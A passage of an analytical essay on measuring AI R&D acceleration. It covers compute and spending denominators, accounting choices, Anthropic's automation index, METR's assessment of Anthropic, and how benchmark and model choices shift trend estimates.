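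Scale-dependent gains weaken the main argument for dividing by compute. A transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the amount of compute used. A developer that adopted the transformer years ago and has had no new ideas since would therefore still see its compute efficiency relative to an LSTM rise each time it bought a bigger cluster.

The result therefore depends on which older method is the reference. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of mixture-of-experts models, transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text. As training runs get bigger, the efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always about twice as efficient. A developer that publishes a compute efficiency figure should name the reference method along with the baseline period. A recent reference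 is better for judging whether current research is speeding up.

The evidence for a widening gap is good over the range Gundlach and colleagues tested. The 352x figure is much less certain, because training runs in 2023 were many thousands of times larger than their experiments. They also found little earlier work on how to scale LSTMs, and better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Their main conclusion was fairly robust, since the same two changes still explained most of the gains when they varied the difference in scaling between the designs by 25% either way. But they didn't study reinforcement learning or anything introduced after 2023, so their results may not describe the gains developers are making now.

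### What scale-dependent gains mean for small developers

If large training runs benefit more from new methods, an efficiency gain measured at a leading developer will overstate the gain a small developer gets from the same methods. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 operations, all the algorithmic progress they studied might come to only about 20x, less than the 32x that chips would gain in ten years under Moore's law, the historical trend of chips doubling in power every two years. Small developers may also miss good ideas, because a method that helps only in large runs will look useless in small ones.

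These effects are probably milder for any company that sells AI models. The H800, a chip that Denain and Wu use in their calculations, can do 10^16 operations in about ten seconds at full speed. Even a small commercial developer trains at a far larger scale, so it already gets much of the transformer's advantage.

Such developers can also compensate for having less compute. Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and it describes how companies like those two try to get more out of each chip. They can also skip experiments that the leaders have already run. A follower that does this will show high progress per unit of research compute even if its own research is unremarkable.

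Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in their data. A company that needs fewer experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% without its Hailuo video models, although that is a lower bound because the calculation still counts the experiments for those models. With only three companies and wide error bars, the data don't show whether followers save on experiments.

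### Operations, chip-hours and chip equivalents

Researchers measure compute in several units, and switching between them can change an acceleration figure. The most basic unit is the operation, a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. Companies more naturally record chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran. Denain and Wu convert between the two with a formula that amounts to:

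chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H800 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and Denain and Wu assume that pre-training achieves 15% to 35% of it. A run of 10^24 operations would then take 0.8 million to 1.9 million chip-hours.

Utilization is usually lower for experiments than for final runs, because chips sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a bug. If a developer moves half its chips from final runs to experiments, its chip-hours stay the same but its operations fall. An engineer who raises utilization from 20% to 30% cuts the chip-hours for a training run by a third without changing the number of operations, so this work counts as progress when compute is measured in chip-hours but not when it is measured in operations.

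Operations aren't a uniform unit either. Calculations on less precise numbers run faster, and Denain and Wu assume a chip can do about 1.5 times as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Some newer chips also do more work in what their makers count as one operation.

A bigger problem with chip-hours is that they count old and new chips equally. Suppose a developer replaces 1,000 H100 chips with 1,000 newer ones that are each 2.5 times as fast, and its research output doubles. Its chip-hours haven't changed, so dividing by them gives an acceleration figure of 2.0x. Measured in H100-equivalents, which count each new chip as 2.5 old ones, its compute has grown 2.5x and the figure is 0.8x. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies report compute in a single unit of this kind.

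The conversion ratios are partly a matter of judgment, because a new chip might be twice as fast as an H100 at training and four times as fast at running agents. This matters for a company like Anthropic, whose contracts cover both GPUs and Google's TPUs. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish their ratios, which would let outsiders check that a company hadn't changed them between two periods.

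Operations are the best unit for measuring compute efficiency, since they describe the training method and don't depend on how well a company runs its data centers. H100-equivalent hours make more sense for research compute as a whole, because the research also uses up the time that chips sit idle between experiments, which a count of operations would miss.

### Why developers keep compute data private

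Compute figures are commercially sensitive, so Chan and colleagues include the distribution of compute among the metrics that governments might collect confidentially and perhaps publish only as industry-wide totals.

Compute data is sensitive partly because so much of the compute goes to experiments. A developer spends most of its research budget finding out what works, and Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns the answer could copy the result for a fraction of the cost. A detailed breakdown could provide hints. If a leading developer suddenly tripled the compute it used for one kind of experiment, its rivals would know where to look. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions from METR's assessment, telling METR they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That explanation covered the redacted evidence in general,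 so it doesn't show how sensitive Anthropic considers compute data.

Broad totals reveal less, and companies disclose some of them when they sell shares to the public. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research budgets this way, and Anthropic disclosed its $8.9 billion. Outsiders have to estimate the totals for other companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch estimates the compute that each of five leading developers uses, which can differ a lot from what the developer owns because some rent most of their chips.

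It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing. Dean and Larsen want companies to log every job and have an independent auditor check the totals. They concede that a developer determined to cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, for example by labeling capability research as something else or using another company's chips. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6% with additional measures.

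## Dividing by spending

Developers keep their compute logs private, but they already have to open their accounts to auditors and tax authorities. Money is also the only common unit for everything research uses, including staff, chips, contractors and purchased data. Accounts show changes that headcount misses. For example, when AI agents replace contractors, fees fall and the compute bill rises.

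Chan and colleagues rate spending data as highly feasible to collect, because companies already track research costs for budgets and taxes. Standard tax definitions of research could also make companies easier to compare. Governments are used to working with financial figures, and some AI laws already cover developers based on their revenue. The newest figures are less reliable, because companies publish them before an audit. For example, Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited, according to Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026).

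### Capital share

The spending measure that Chan and colleagues propose is the capital share:

capital share = compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100

Total research spending includes labor, compute and other costs. An imaginary developer that spends $600 million on research compute, $300 million on staff and $100 million on data has a capital share of 60%. Chan and colleagues expect this share to rise as AI takes over work from people, because the company then pays for chips instead of salaries. But they warn that it could also rise because of larger training runs, changes in the price of compute or waste. The table shows three ways the developer's share could reach 70%.

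| What happened | Compute | Staff | Other | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $600M | $300M | $100M | 60% |
| Agents replace a third of the staff | $700M | $200M | $100M | 70% |
| Training runs get bigger | $933M | $300M | $100M | 70% |
| Compute gets 56% more expensive | $933M | $300M | $100M | 70% |

The developer's accounts are identical in the last two cases, although it has much more compute in one and no more in the other. Chan and colleagues suggest combining the capital share with a breakdown of compute use, which would separate spending on agents from spending on training. Distinguishing bigger training runs from more expensive chips would also require price data.

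Such a breakdown might show that automation accounts for little of the compute bill. AI-driven research used only about 12% of Anthropic's research compute in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). However, IT之家 reported 12% as safety's share of AI-led research, so one of the outlets may have misread Anthropic's post.

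The capital share can also stay flat despite automation. If a company keeps hiring while AI takes over some of the work, as Anthropic has done, salaries may grow as fast as the compute bill.

### Effective researchers

Using spending as a denominator over time requires a deflator, a price index that removes the effect of changing prices. If a developer gives everyone a 10% raise, it spends more but has no more researchers.

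The best-known way to do this comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a study of research productivity across many industries. They divide research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, which gives the number of "effective researchers" the money could hire:

effective researchers = research spending ÷ skilled wage

research productivity = rate of improvement ÷ effective researchers

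For example, $100 million at a wage of $50,000 and $300 million at a wage of $150,000 both buy 2,000 effective researchers. The method also adjusts for skill, since someone who earns twice the standard wage counts as two effective researchers.

The most famous result in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* concerns Moore's law. Chips kept improving at a constant rate, but the number of effective researchers needed to sustain this rose 18-fold from the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported. The blog Nintil mentions a 2020 follow-up by Böeing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States.

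The pace of chip progress over time held steady over those decades, so its acceleration figure is 1x. Dividing by effective researchers gives about 0.06x for the same period. If AI research also gets harder as it advances, its output per dollar will tend to fall even after adjusting for prices. A developer whose figure stays at 1.0x may then be getting substantial help from AI that offsets the decline. Nobody has established how fast output per dollar would fall without AI, so it is hard to tell how much help a given figure implies.

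### The falling price of compute

Dividing by a wage makes sense when most of the money goes to people. Bloom and colleagues also justify it for research that uses equipment, with a model in which research consumes the same goods as the rest of the economy. In the model, wages rise in proportion to output per worker, so spending divided by the wage is proportional to the share of the economy's output that goes to research, multiplied by the size of the workforce. But the model has only one kind of good, with one price, so it doesn't allow the price of research equipment to fall faster than other prices.

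Compute does get cheaper faster. If chips doubled in power every two years and their price stayed the same, the price of a unit of compute would fall by about 29% a year. Suppose a developer spends $300 million on staff and $700 million on compute in each of two years. Pay rises by 5% and the price of compute falls by 30%. With a wage deflator, the developer's inputs appear to shrink to 0.95x. In fact it has 0.95x as much labor but 1.43x as much compute. Weighting each by its share of spending gives:

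growth in inputs = 0.95^0.3 × 1.43^0.7 ≈ 1.26

If research output also grows 1.26x, the developer is no more productive than before. The wage deflator still gives an apparent acceleration of 1.33x, all of it due to cheaper chips. Shifts in the price of compute can even change which of two developers gets more research per dollar.

A wage deflator can also give the wrong result for labor spending. If developers bid against each other until AI researchers earn three times as much, while skilled wages elsewhere stay the same, the same people count as three times as many effective researchers. A deflator for this industry would have to track the pay of AI researchers.

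The obvious solution is to give compute its own deflator, but the price of compute depends on how one measures it. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew only 2.6x. If a developer's own capacity grew at those rates while its compute bill doubled, the price of compute fell by 57% on the first measure and 23% on the second. Counting chips would be a worse measure because it misses gains in compute per chip. Epoch AI found that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65% in one quarter of 2026, while the compute they provided doubled.

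The price of a fixed capability, such as the cost of having a model solve a certain problem, would also be the wrong deflator. It falls when researchers find better methods as well as when chips get cheaper, so deflating by it would count better methods as extra input and cancel out the progress the figure is supposed to measure.

A developer could build a suitable index by dividing its compute bill by the H100-equivalent hours it used. Outsiders can only make a crude estimate. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. Dividing the 2025 spending by that capacity gives about $10,000 per H100-equivalent for the year. If OpenAI only reached that capacity at the end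 of 2025, the true price was higher.

Compute can also get more expensive. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute bill, on compute under short-term commitments. It said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. The company didn't disclose the size of the premium, but if it was 50%, the same compute would have cost $3.3 billion under longer contracts. The higher price would have raised the whole bill by about 20% without adding any compute.

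### What leading developers spend

Epoch AI has broken down spending at MiniMax, Z.ai and Anthropic. Its figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the companies' own filings, but it calls its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
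| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | included in staff | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

These figures give a rough capital share of 59% at Anthropic, 51% at MiniMax and 60% at Z.ai, if everything except compute for customers counts as research. The true shares are probably higher, because some staff and other costs have nothing to do with research. Leaving out the "other" row raises the share to 75% at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai, which puts MiniMax ahead of Z.ai.

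Anthropic's compute spending has since grown from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That is growth of 3.8x, close to the 4x a year that You estimates over a longer period, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. These totals cover both research and serving customers.

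Anthropic's total operating expenses in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, up from $10.6 billion in the second, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Compute was therefore a little over half of the total. OpenAI spends more on compute than Anthropic and projects that its compute spending will reach $121 billion by 2028, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

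### Cost shares as weights

Deflating staff and compute spending separately leaves the amount of labor and the amount of compute, with dollars supplying only the weights. These weights are useful because the exponents in the production function are so uncertain. If an extra dollar of compute produced more research than an extra dollar of staff, a company would shift money to compute until the two were equal. With a Cobb-Douglas function, it would then spend a fraction a of its research budget on labor, where a is the exponent on labor.

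Epoch AI's figures for Anthropic would put the exponent a at 0.41 or less, since at most $2.9 billion of the $7.0 billion went to research staff. With a at 0.41, Kwa's estimated researcher uplift of 2.83x becomes a research speedup of 1.53x, compared with 1.77x at 0.55.

This estimate depends heavily on what the accounts include. Epoch AI's total is based on a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization. Anthropic later disclosed a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026). With revenue of about $4.5 billion, that implies expenses of at least $12.5 billion, or $2.8 billion more than Epoch AI's total. If the entire difference were pay for researchers, *a* could be as high as 0.58, and the research speedup would be 1.83x. This is an extreme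 case, because some of the difference is probably depreciation.

The theory also assumes that a company can buy as much compute and hire as many researchers as it wants at current prices. Anthropic pays high prices for short-term compute, which suggests that an extra chip is worth more to it than its average chip costs. Its spending would then understate how much compute matters, and the true a would be lower. A shortage of good researchers would have the opposite effect if their pay hadn't caught up with their value.

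The same reasoning suggests that the capital share is an unreliable sign of automation. With fixed exponents, the share stays the same no matter how much faster AI makes each researcher. It rises if AI takes over tasks in a way that lowers a. It also rises if labor and compute are complements, because faster researchers need more compute to stay busy, and falls if the two are substitutes. A flat capital share is therefore weak evidence that AI isn't helping.

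### Accounting choices

Two developers with the same staff and chips can report different spending. The largest differences come from how they pay for chips. A developer that rents chips records the cost as it uses them, while one that buys them pays up front and then usually spreads the cost over the chips' expected life (depreciation).

A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion on staff and $1 billion on rented chips in its first year. In the second year it keeps the same staff and chips and adds more chips, which would cost $3 billion to buy or $1.2 billion a year to rent. Its research output doubles.

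| How the developer records the new chips | Spending in year 2 | Growth | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full purchase price | $5.0B | 2.5x | 0.8x |
| Rent | $3.2B | 1.6x | 1.25x |
| Depreciation over three years | $3.0B | 1.5x | 1.33x |
| Depreciation over six years | $2.5B | 1.25x | 1.6x |

Choosing between three and six years means guessing how long the chips will stay useful, and here that choice changes the figure from 1.33x to 1.6x. Interest also complicates the comparison, because rent normally covers the owner's cost of borrowing, while a developer that borrows to buy chips usually records the interest separately from its operating expenses. Epoch AI leaves financing costs out of its breakdown.

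OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper capacity from Anthropic Direct, its own dedicated infrastructure, as it becomes available. This switch can change reported spending even if the amount of compute stays the same. Anthropic has also committed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for compute. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, so the total doesn't belong in any one year's denominator.

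Companies that make their own chips have to decide what price to charge themselves. Google could charge its AI lab, Google DeepMind, what a TPU costs to make and run, or what an outside customer would pay to rent one. It is also unclear how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and other uses, so Epoch AI thinks DeepMind's compute could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

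Every developer's recorded research spending depends on how it values its own use of AI agents. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* describes an estimate that coding-agent use by OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has been doubling roughly every month. If this use grew from $10 million to $80 million a month over three months while other research spending stayed at $100 million a month, total spending would grow 1.64x. If running the agents costs 60% of the customer price, and they were valued at that cost instead, total spending would grow only 1.40x. Customer prices also change for commercial reasons. Price cuts and discounts lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Nolan. If a developer values its agents at customer prices, a price cut reduces its recorded research spending even though the agents do as much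 work as before.

Prices between separate companies aren't always ordinary market prices either. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI paid close to half of its $34 billion in costs to Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI. A supplier may offer different terms to a customer it partly owns.

Stock-based pay distorts spending figures because its recorded cost depends on the company's valuation. If the valuation doubles before a new grant, the same number of shares is recorded at twice the cost, although the researcher does the same work. Many startups also grant shares that employees receive only once the company has gone public. US accounting rules can then put years of this pay into one quarter, which would look like a burst of spending. But leaving out stock-based pay would greatly understate the cost of researchers at a company that pays them largely in shares.

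Anthropic's operating expenses grew about 1.65x between the second and third quarters. Excluding stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, they grew only about 1.54x, based on the adjusted profit margins that Nolan reports. The donation charges alone were $2.0 billion in the third quarter and paid for no research.

Developers also have to decide which costs count as research and which as product costs. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each present their profitability both with and without training costs, and argues that training is now part of the cost of making the product. That argument has some merit, because a company can't keep selling access to its models for long without training new ones. But the same training run may also test new research ideas, and developers use its results to guide the next model. If a developer moves $1 billion of a $4 billion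 training budget from research to product costs, its research spending falls and its output per dollar rises, even though the work hasn't changed. A developer can largely solve this problem for its own acceleration figure by applying one rule to both periods, but comparisons between developers would still require them all to use the same rule.

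## Measuring output without dividing by inputs

Anyone who divides by headcount, compute or spending has to decide what counts as an input, and a developer can often change the result by reclassifying a contractor or a training run. Two measures avoid this problem because they don't use inputs. One is the share of research work that AI does, and the other is the pace of progress, measured as improvement in capability per unit of time.

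### Claude's share of Anthropic's research

Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from its R&D automation index. According to IT之家, the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It sorted them into 542 groups at several levels of detail, and the 378 most specific groups average about 40 tasks each. Anthropic then used Claude to study how the company carries out these tasks and how much of the work AI does, and a separate Claude model to rate the level of automation.

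The ratings use Epoch AI's proposed scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. In August 2026, none of the work reached AL5. Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at the level of collaboration or higher, so Claude collaborated without leading on roughly two thirds of the work.

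The percentage can change a lot depending on how much weight each kind of work gets. IT之家 describes the sampling and the ratings but doesn't mention any weights. The table shows an imaginary developer with only three kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Staff hours | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 60 | 100 | AI |
| Running experiments | 30 | 200 | People |
| Choosing what to study | 10 | 300 | People |

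AI leads 33% of the kinds of work, 60% of the tasks and 17% of the hours. If work is weighted by staff hours, bug fixing counts for less once AI leads it, because people spend less time on it. Weighting by importance would avoid this problem, but someone would have to judge how important each kind of work is.

The date of the sample also matters. A list of tasks from July includes work that people take on only because Claude has reduced the effort it takes. Kwa mentions Tom Cunningham's name for such work, "Cadillac tasks". The list also leaves out anything people had stopped doing by July. Claude's share in August would probably be lower if the tasks were drawn from February.

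Because Claude models ran the study and gave the ratings, any consistent misjudgment of Claude's role would affect every category. Anthropic could check for this by having its engineers rate a sample of the same tasks. It also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor measures like this one.

Even with perfect ratings, the share of work Claude leads can jump after a small change, because it counts only work above a threshold. Suppose leading a category means doing at least 80% of the work in it, and Claude did 75% of the work in 26 out of 100 categories in February and 85% in August. The share of work Claude leads would rise from zero to 26%, although Claude's part in those categories grew by only ten percentage points.

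Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) nevertheless extrapolated the index in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They found that the trend in Anthropic's automation levels points to late 2027 for an AI system so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. That date could be too late, because the extrapolation assumes that automation doesn't speed up further automation, or too early, because the remaining categories may be the hardest to hand over to AI.

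### Writing code and leading research

Claude's share of Anthropic's code is much higher than the share of research it leads. The securities filing that gave the 45x figure for code per engineer also put Claude's share of code contributions at over 90% in September 2026.

The two shares differ partly because Claude can write the code for work that a person leads. If an engineer plans an experiment, has Claude write 500 lines of code for it and then checks the result, Claude wrote all the code but the engineer led the work. The code share is close to the share of research in which Claude at least collaborates, which was also over 90%.

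Claude's research judgment has also lagged behind its coding. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the researcher's. The two matched 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Researchers can't yet leave Claude in charge if they have to correct its direction at about a third of difficult decisions.

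Claude's share of the code also has little room left to rise, so small differences in it now matter. If code per engineer is 45 times the 2024 level and people still write 10% of it, then each engineer writes 4.5 times as much code by hand as in 2024, which is hard to believe. For handwritten code per engineer to be no higher than all code per engineer in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is consistent with "over 90%" but well above what most readers would take that to mean. It is also possible that the two figures count different kinds of code.

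### Why a higher share need not mean faster progress

Suppose a developer's work consists of tasks done one after another, and AI takes over some of them. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering that The Decoder also applies to Anthropic, gives the effect on speed:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Here s is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured by the time people used to need for it, and k is how many times faster AI does that work.

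| Share AI takes over | AI as fast as people | AI 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.0x | 1.31x | 1.35x |
| 50% | 1.0x | 1.82x | 2.0x |
| 90% | 1.0x | 5.3x | 10x |

In the first column, AI goes from doing a quarter of the work to nearly all of it, and nothing speeds up. This can happen when people weren't the slow part. A four-day experiment takes just as long whether a researcher or an agent starts it. It can also happen when the agent finishes quickly but its work has to wait for human review.

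AI's share of tasks can even rise without AI taking over any of the work people already do. If people complete 100 tasks a month and agents add 300 low-value tasks, AI's share is 75%, but people are still doing all the work they did before. According to Benzinga, the same Risk Report that put Anthropic's speedup below 2x described Claude as writing a "large majority" of merged code.

The last column shows the most that the 26% could contribute. If Claude did that part of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, Anthropic's research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For AI to have doubled the speed, it must also have helped a lot with work that people still lead. An index that reports only the AI-led share would miss this help, so the share of collaborative work is worth publishing too.

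Progress can also speed up while AI's share of the work stays the same, for example because a researcher finds a better training method. Once AI does all the work, the share stays at 100% no matter how much faster research gets. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers coordinate to slow down, which is another reason not to read them as a measure of what its models can do. A rule that people must approve each step, for example, would immediately lower the share even if the models stayed the same.

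### The case for dividing only by time

The argument for calendar time starts with the people outside the company. If a government needs three years to pass a law and put it into effect, and AI progress doubles in speed, the law will take effect after what used to be six years of progress. It doesn't matter to the government whether the extra progress came from AI researchers, human researchers or chips.

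Chan and colleagues come close to this argument. They point out that understanding and responding to a new technology already takes years, and that these processes may not speed up along with AI. Workers could lose their jobs faster than they can retrain, and governments under time pressure might pass rules that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Chan and colleagues discuss acceleration from automated research, but their argument applies whatever the cause. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* raises a similar concern about many years of progress happening within months, with large effects on national security and society.

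However, institutions aren't entirely fixed. Chan and colleagues add that faster progress could get policymakers' attention, and that AI forecasting tools could help people adapt. They also think the order in which capabilities arrive matters. If AI speeds up the discovery of software vulnerabilities before it speeds up fixing them, a single figure for overall pace won't show the problem. Ideally, a society would have a separate figure for each capability that concerns it, so that it could tell how fast it must adapt.

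### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough attempt to measure a developer's pace is METR's assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny, METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica adds that the METR staff saw employee surveys but didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

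METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Claude, mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and turned it down, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway through, before METR reached any conclusion.

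The main evidence METR could publish is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). The table compares the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration figure |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Range across alternative ways of doing the analysis | 1.1x to 2.9x |
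| With models from all developers included | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2x, and 1.3x or 3x would not surprise it |

The 95% interval allows for chance variation within one way of doing the analysis. When METR makes other choices in the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. The overall judgment also takes the private evidence into account. According to Brinsa, most of the METR staff involved shared that judgment.

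METR offers two possible reasons for the drop to 1.4x. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is a correction. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. That would make the Anthropic-only figure more trustworthy, because benchmark tuning would distort the combined trend more.

Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking the rest of the case. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal.

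The redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about them. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also warned that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies, so readers have reason to care what terms the next evaluator negotiates.

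### What one index point means

A single benchmark can't measure pace over several years, because models soon reach the top score and any further progress doesn't show. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of a published paper, Anthropic reports that AI systems went from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. To avoid this problem, an index such as Epoch AI's combines older, easier benchmarks with newer, harder ones on a single scale.

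The method comes from educational testing, where different students may take different exams. Each AI model gets one number for its ability. Each question or benchmark gets a difficulty and a number, a, for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. For the math index in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI uses this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

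A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. If a is 0.1 for some benchmark, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty gets 50% right, a model 10 points better gets 73%, and one 20 points better gets 88%.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. That doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable, because Epoch AI could just as well have set the two at 0 and 1. The 20-point gap between them is still a useful yardstick. A single point is small. Epoch AI scores the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 134.3, about 4 points above the original, with an uncertainty range of 129.9 to 138.7.

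*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) gives the recent trend for Anthropic's models on METR's graph as 29 points a year, so a gap of 1.6 points equals about three weeks of progress. If that trend is 1.9 times the old one, the old one was about 15 points a year. Anthropic's points may not be exactly equivalent to Epoch AI's. If they are, a gain as big as the one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 used to take about 16 months and now takes about eight.

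The size of the unit doesn't affect an acceleration figure, because making each point twice as large would halve both slopes. But the figure depends on the assumption that a point at the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point at the bottom. For example, METR's time horizons measure how long a task AI can complete. Suppose the horizon doubles every six months, from one hour to four hours after a year and 16 hours after two. The gain in the second year is four times as big as in the first if measured in hours, but the same if measured in doublings. Epoch AI measures time horizons in doublings. Progress has sped up even on that scale, according to The Next Web, which reports that the doubling time fell from seven months to roughly four, an acceleration of about 1.75x.

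Measurement also gets less reliable near the top of a benchmark. With the formula above and a at 0.1, going from 50% to 52% correct takes 0.8 points of ability, but going from 95% to 97% takes 5.3 points, or more than two months of progress on Anthropic's recent trend. A few faulty questions could account for a two-percentage-point change in score. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly close to their maximum, so the most recent scores, which matter most for the acceleration, may be the least reliable.

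### How the choice of benchmarks changes the slope

Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated on four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and checked which one best predicted the following six months. On its capabilities index, METR's time horizons and its math index, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

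The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused recent training on working under such limits. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed a change.

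The three measures that sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train a model by reinforcement learning on millions of such problems, which they can't easily do for tasks such as managing a project or judging whether a research idea is worth pursuing. METR's estimate has the same limit, since it covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to real-world work. This weakens the case for using the estimate to measure what society has to adapt to.

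### How the choice of models changes the slope

The result also depends on which developers' models are included in the trend. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by separating the trend by developer. The industry's best scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024. On nostalgebraist's reading, that acceleration came from OpenAI, the first to introduce reasoning models, while Anthropic's models stayed on their old trend. Growth in Anthropic's scores then sped up by a similar factor in late 2025.

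Each company therefore doubled its pace once, at different times, and the industry isn't moving at four times its original rate. Nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale training for reasoning, which arrived a year later than it did at OpenAI. This would also help explain why METR's figure falls to 1.4x when all developers are included, because OpenAI's acceleration happened during the baseline period.

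Whether unreleased models are included also matters. Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump when Mythos came out and an otherwise unchanged trend. A jump can easily look like an acceleration. If scores normally rise by 15 points a year and one new model adds an extra 10, that year's rate of improvement is 1.67x the normal rate, but the next year's is back to 1x.

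According to Mowshowitz, adding newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x and makes it hard to argue that there was only a jump. Dprkay redrew METR's graph with several sets of models and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well. The internal models don't count against nostalgebraist's explanation, because a new training method could make the trend permanently steeper.

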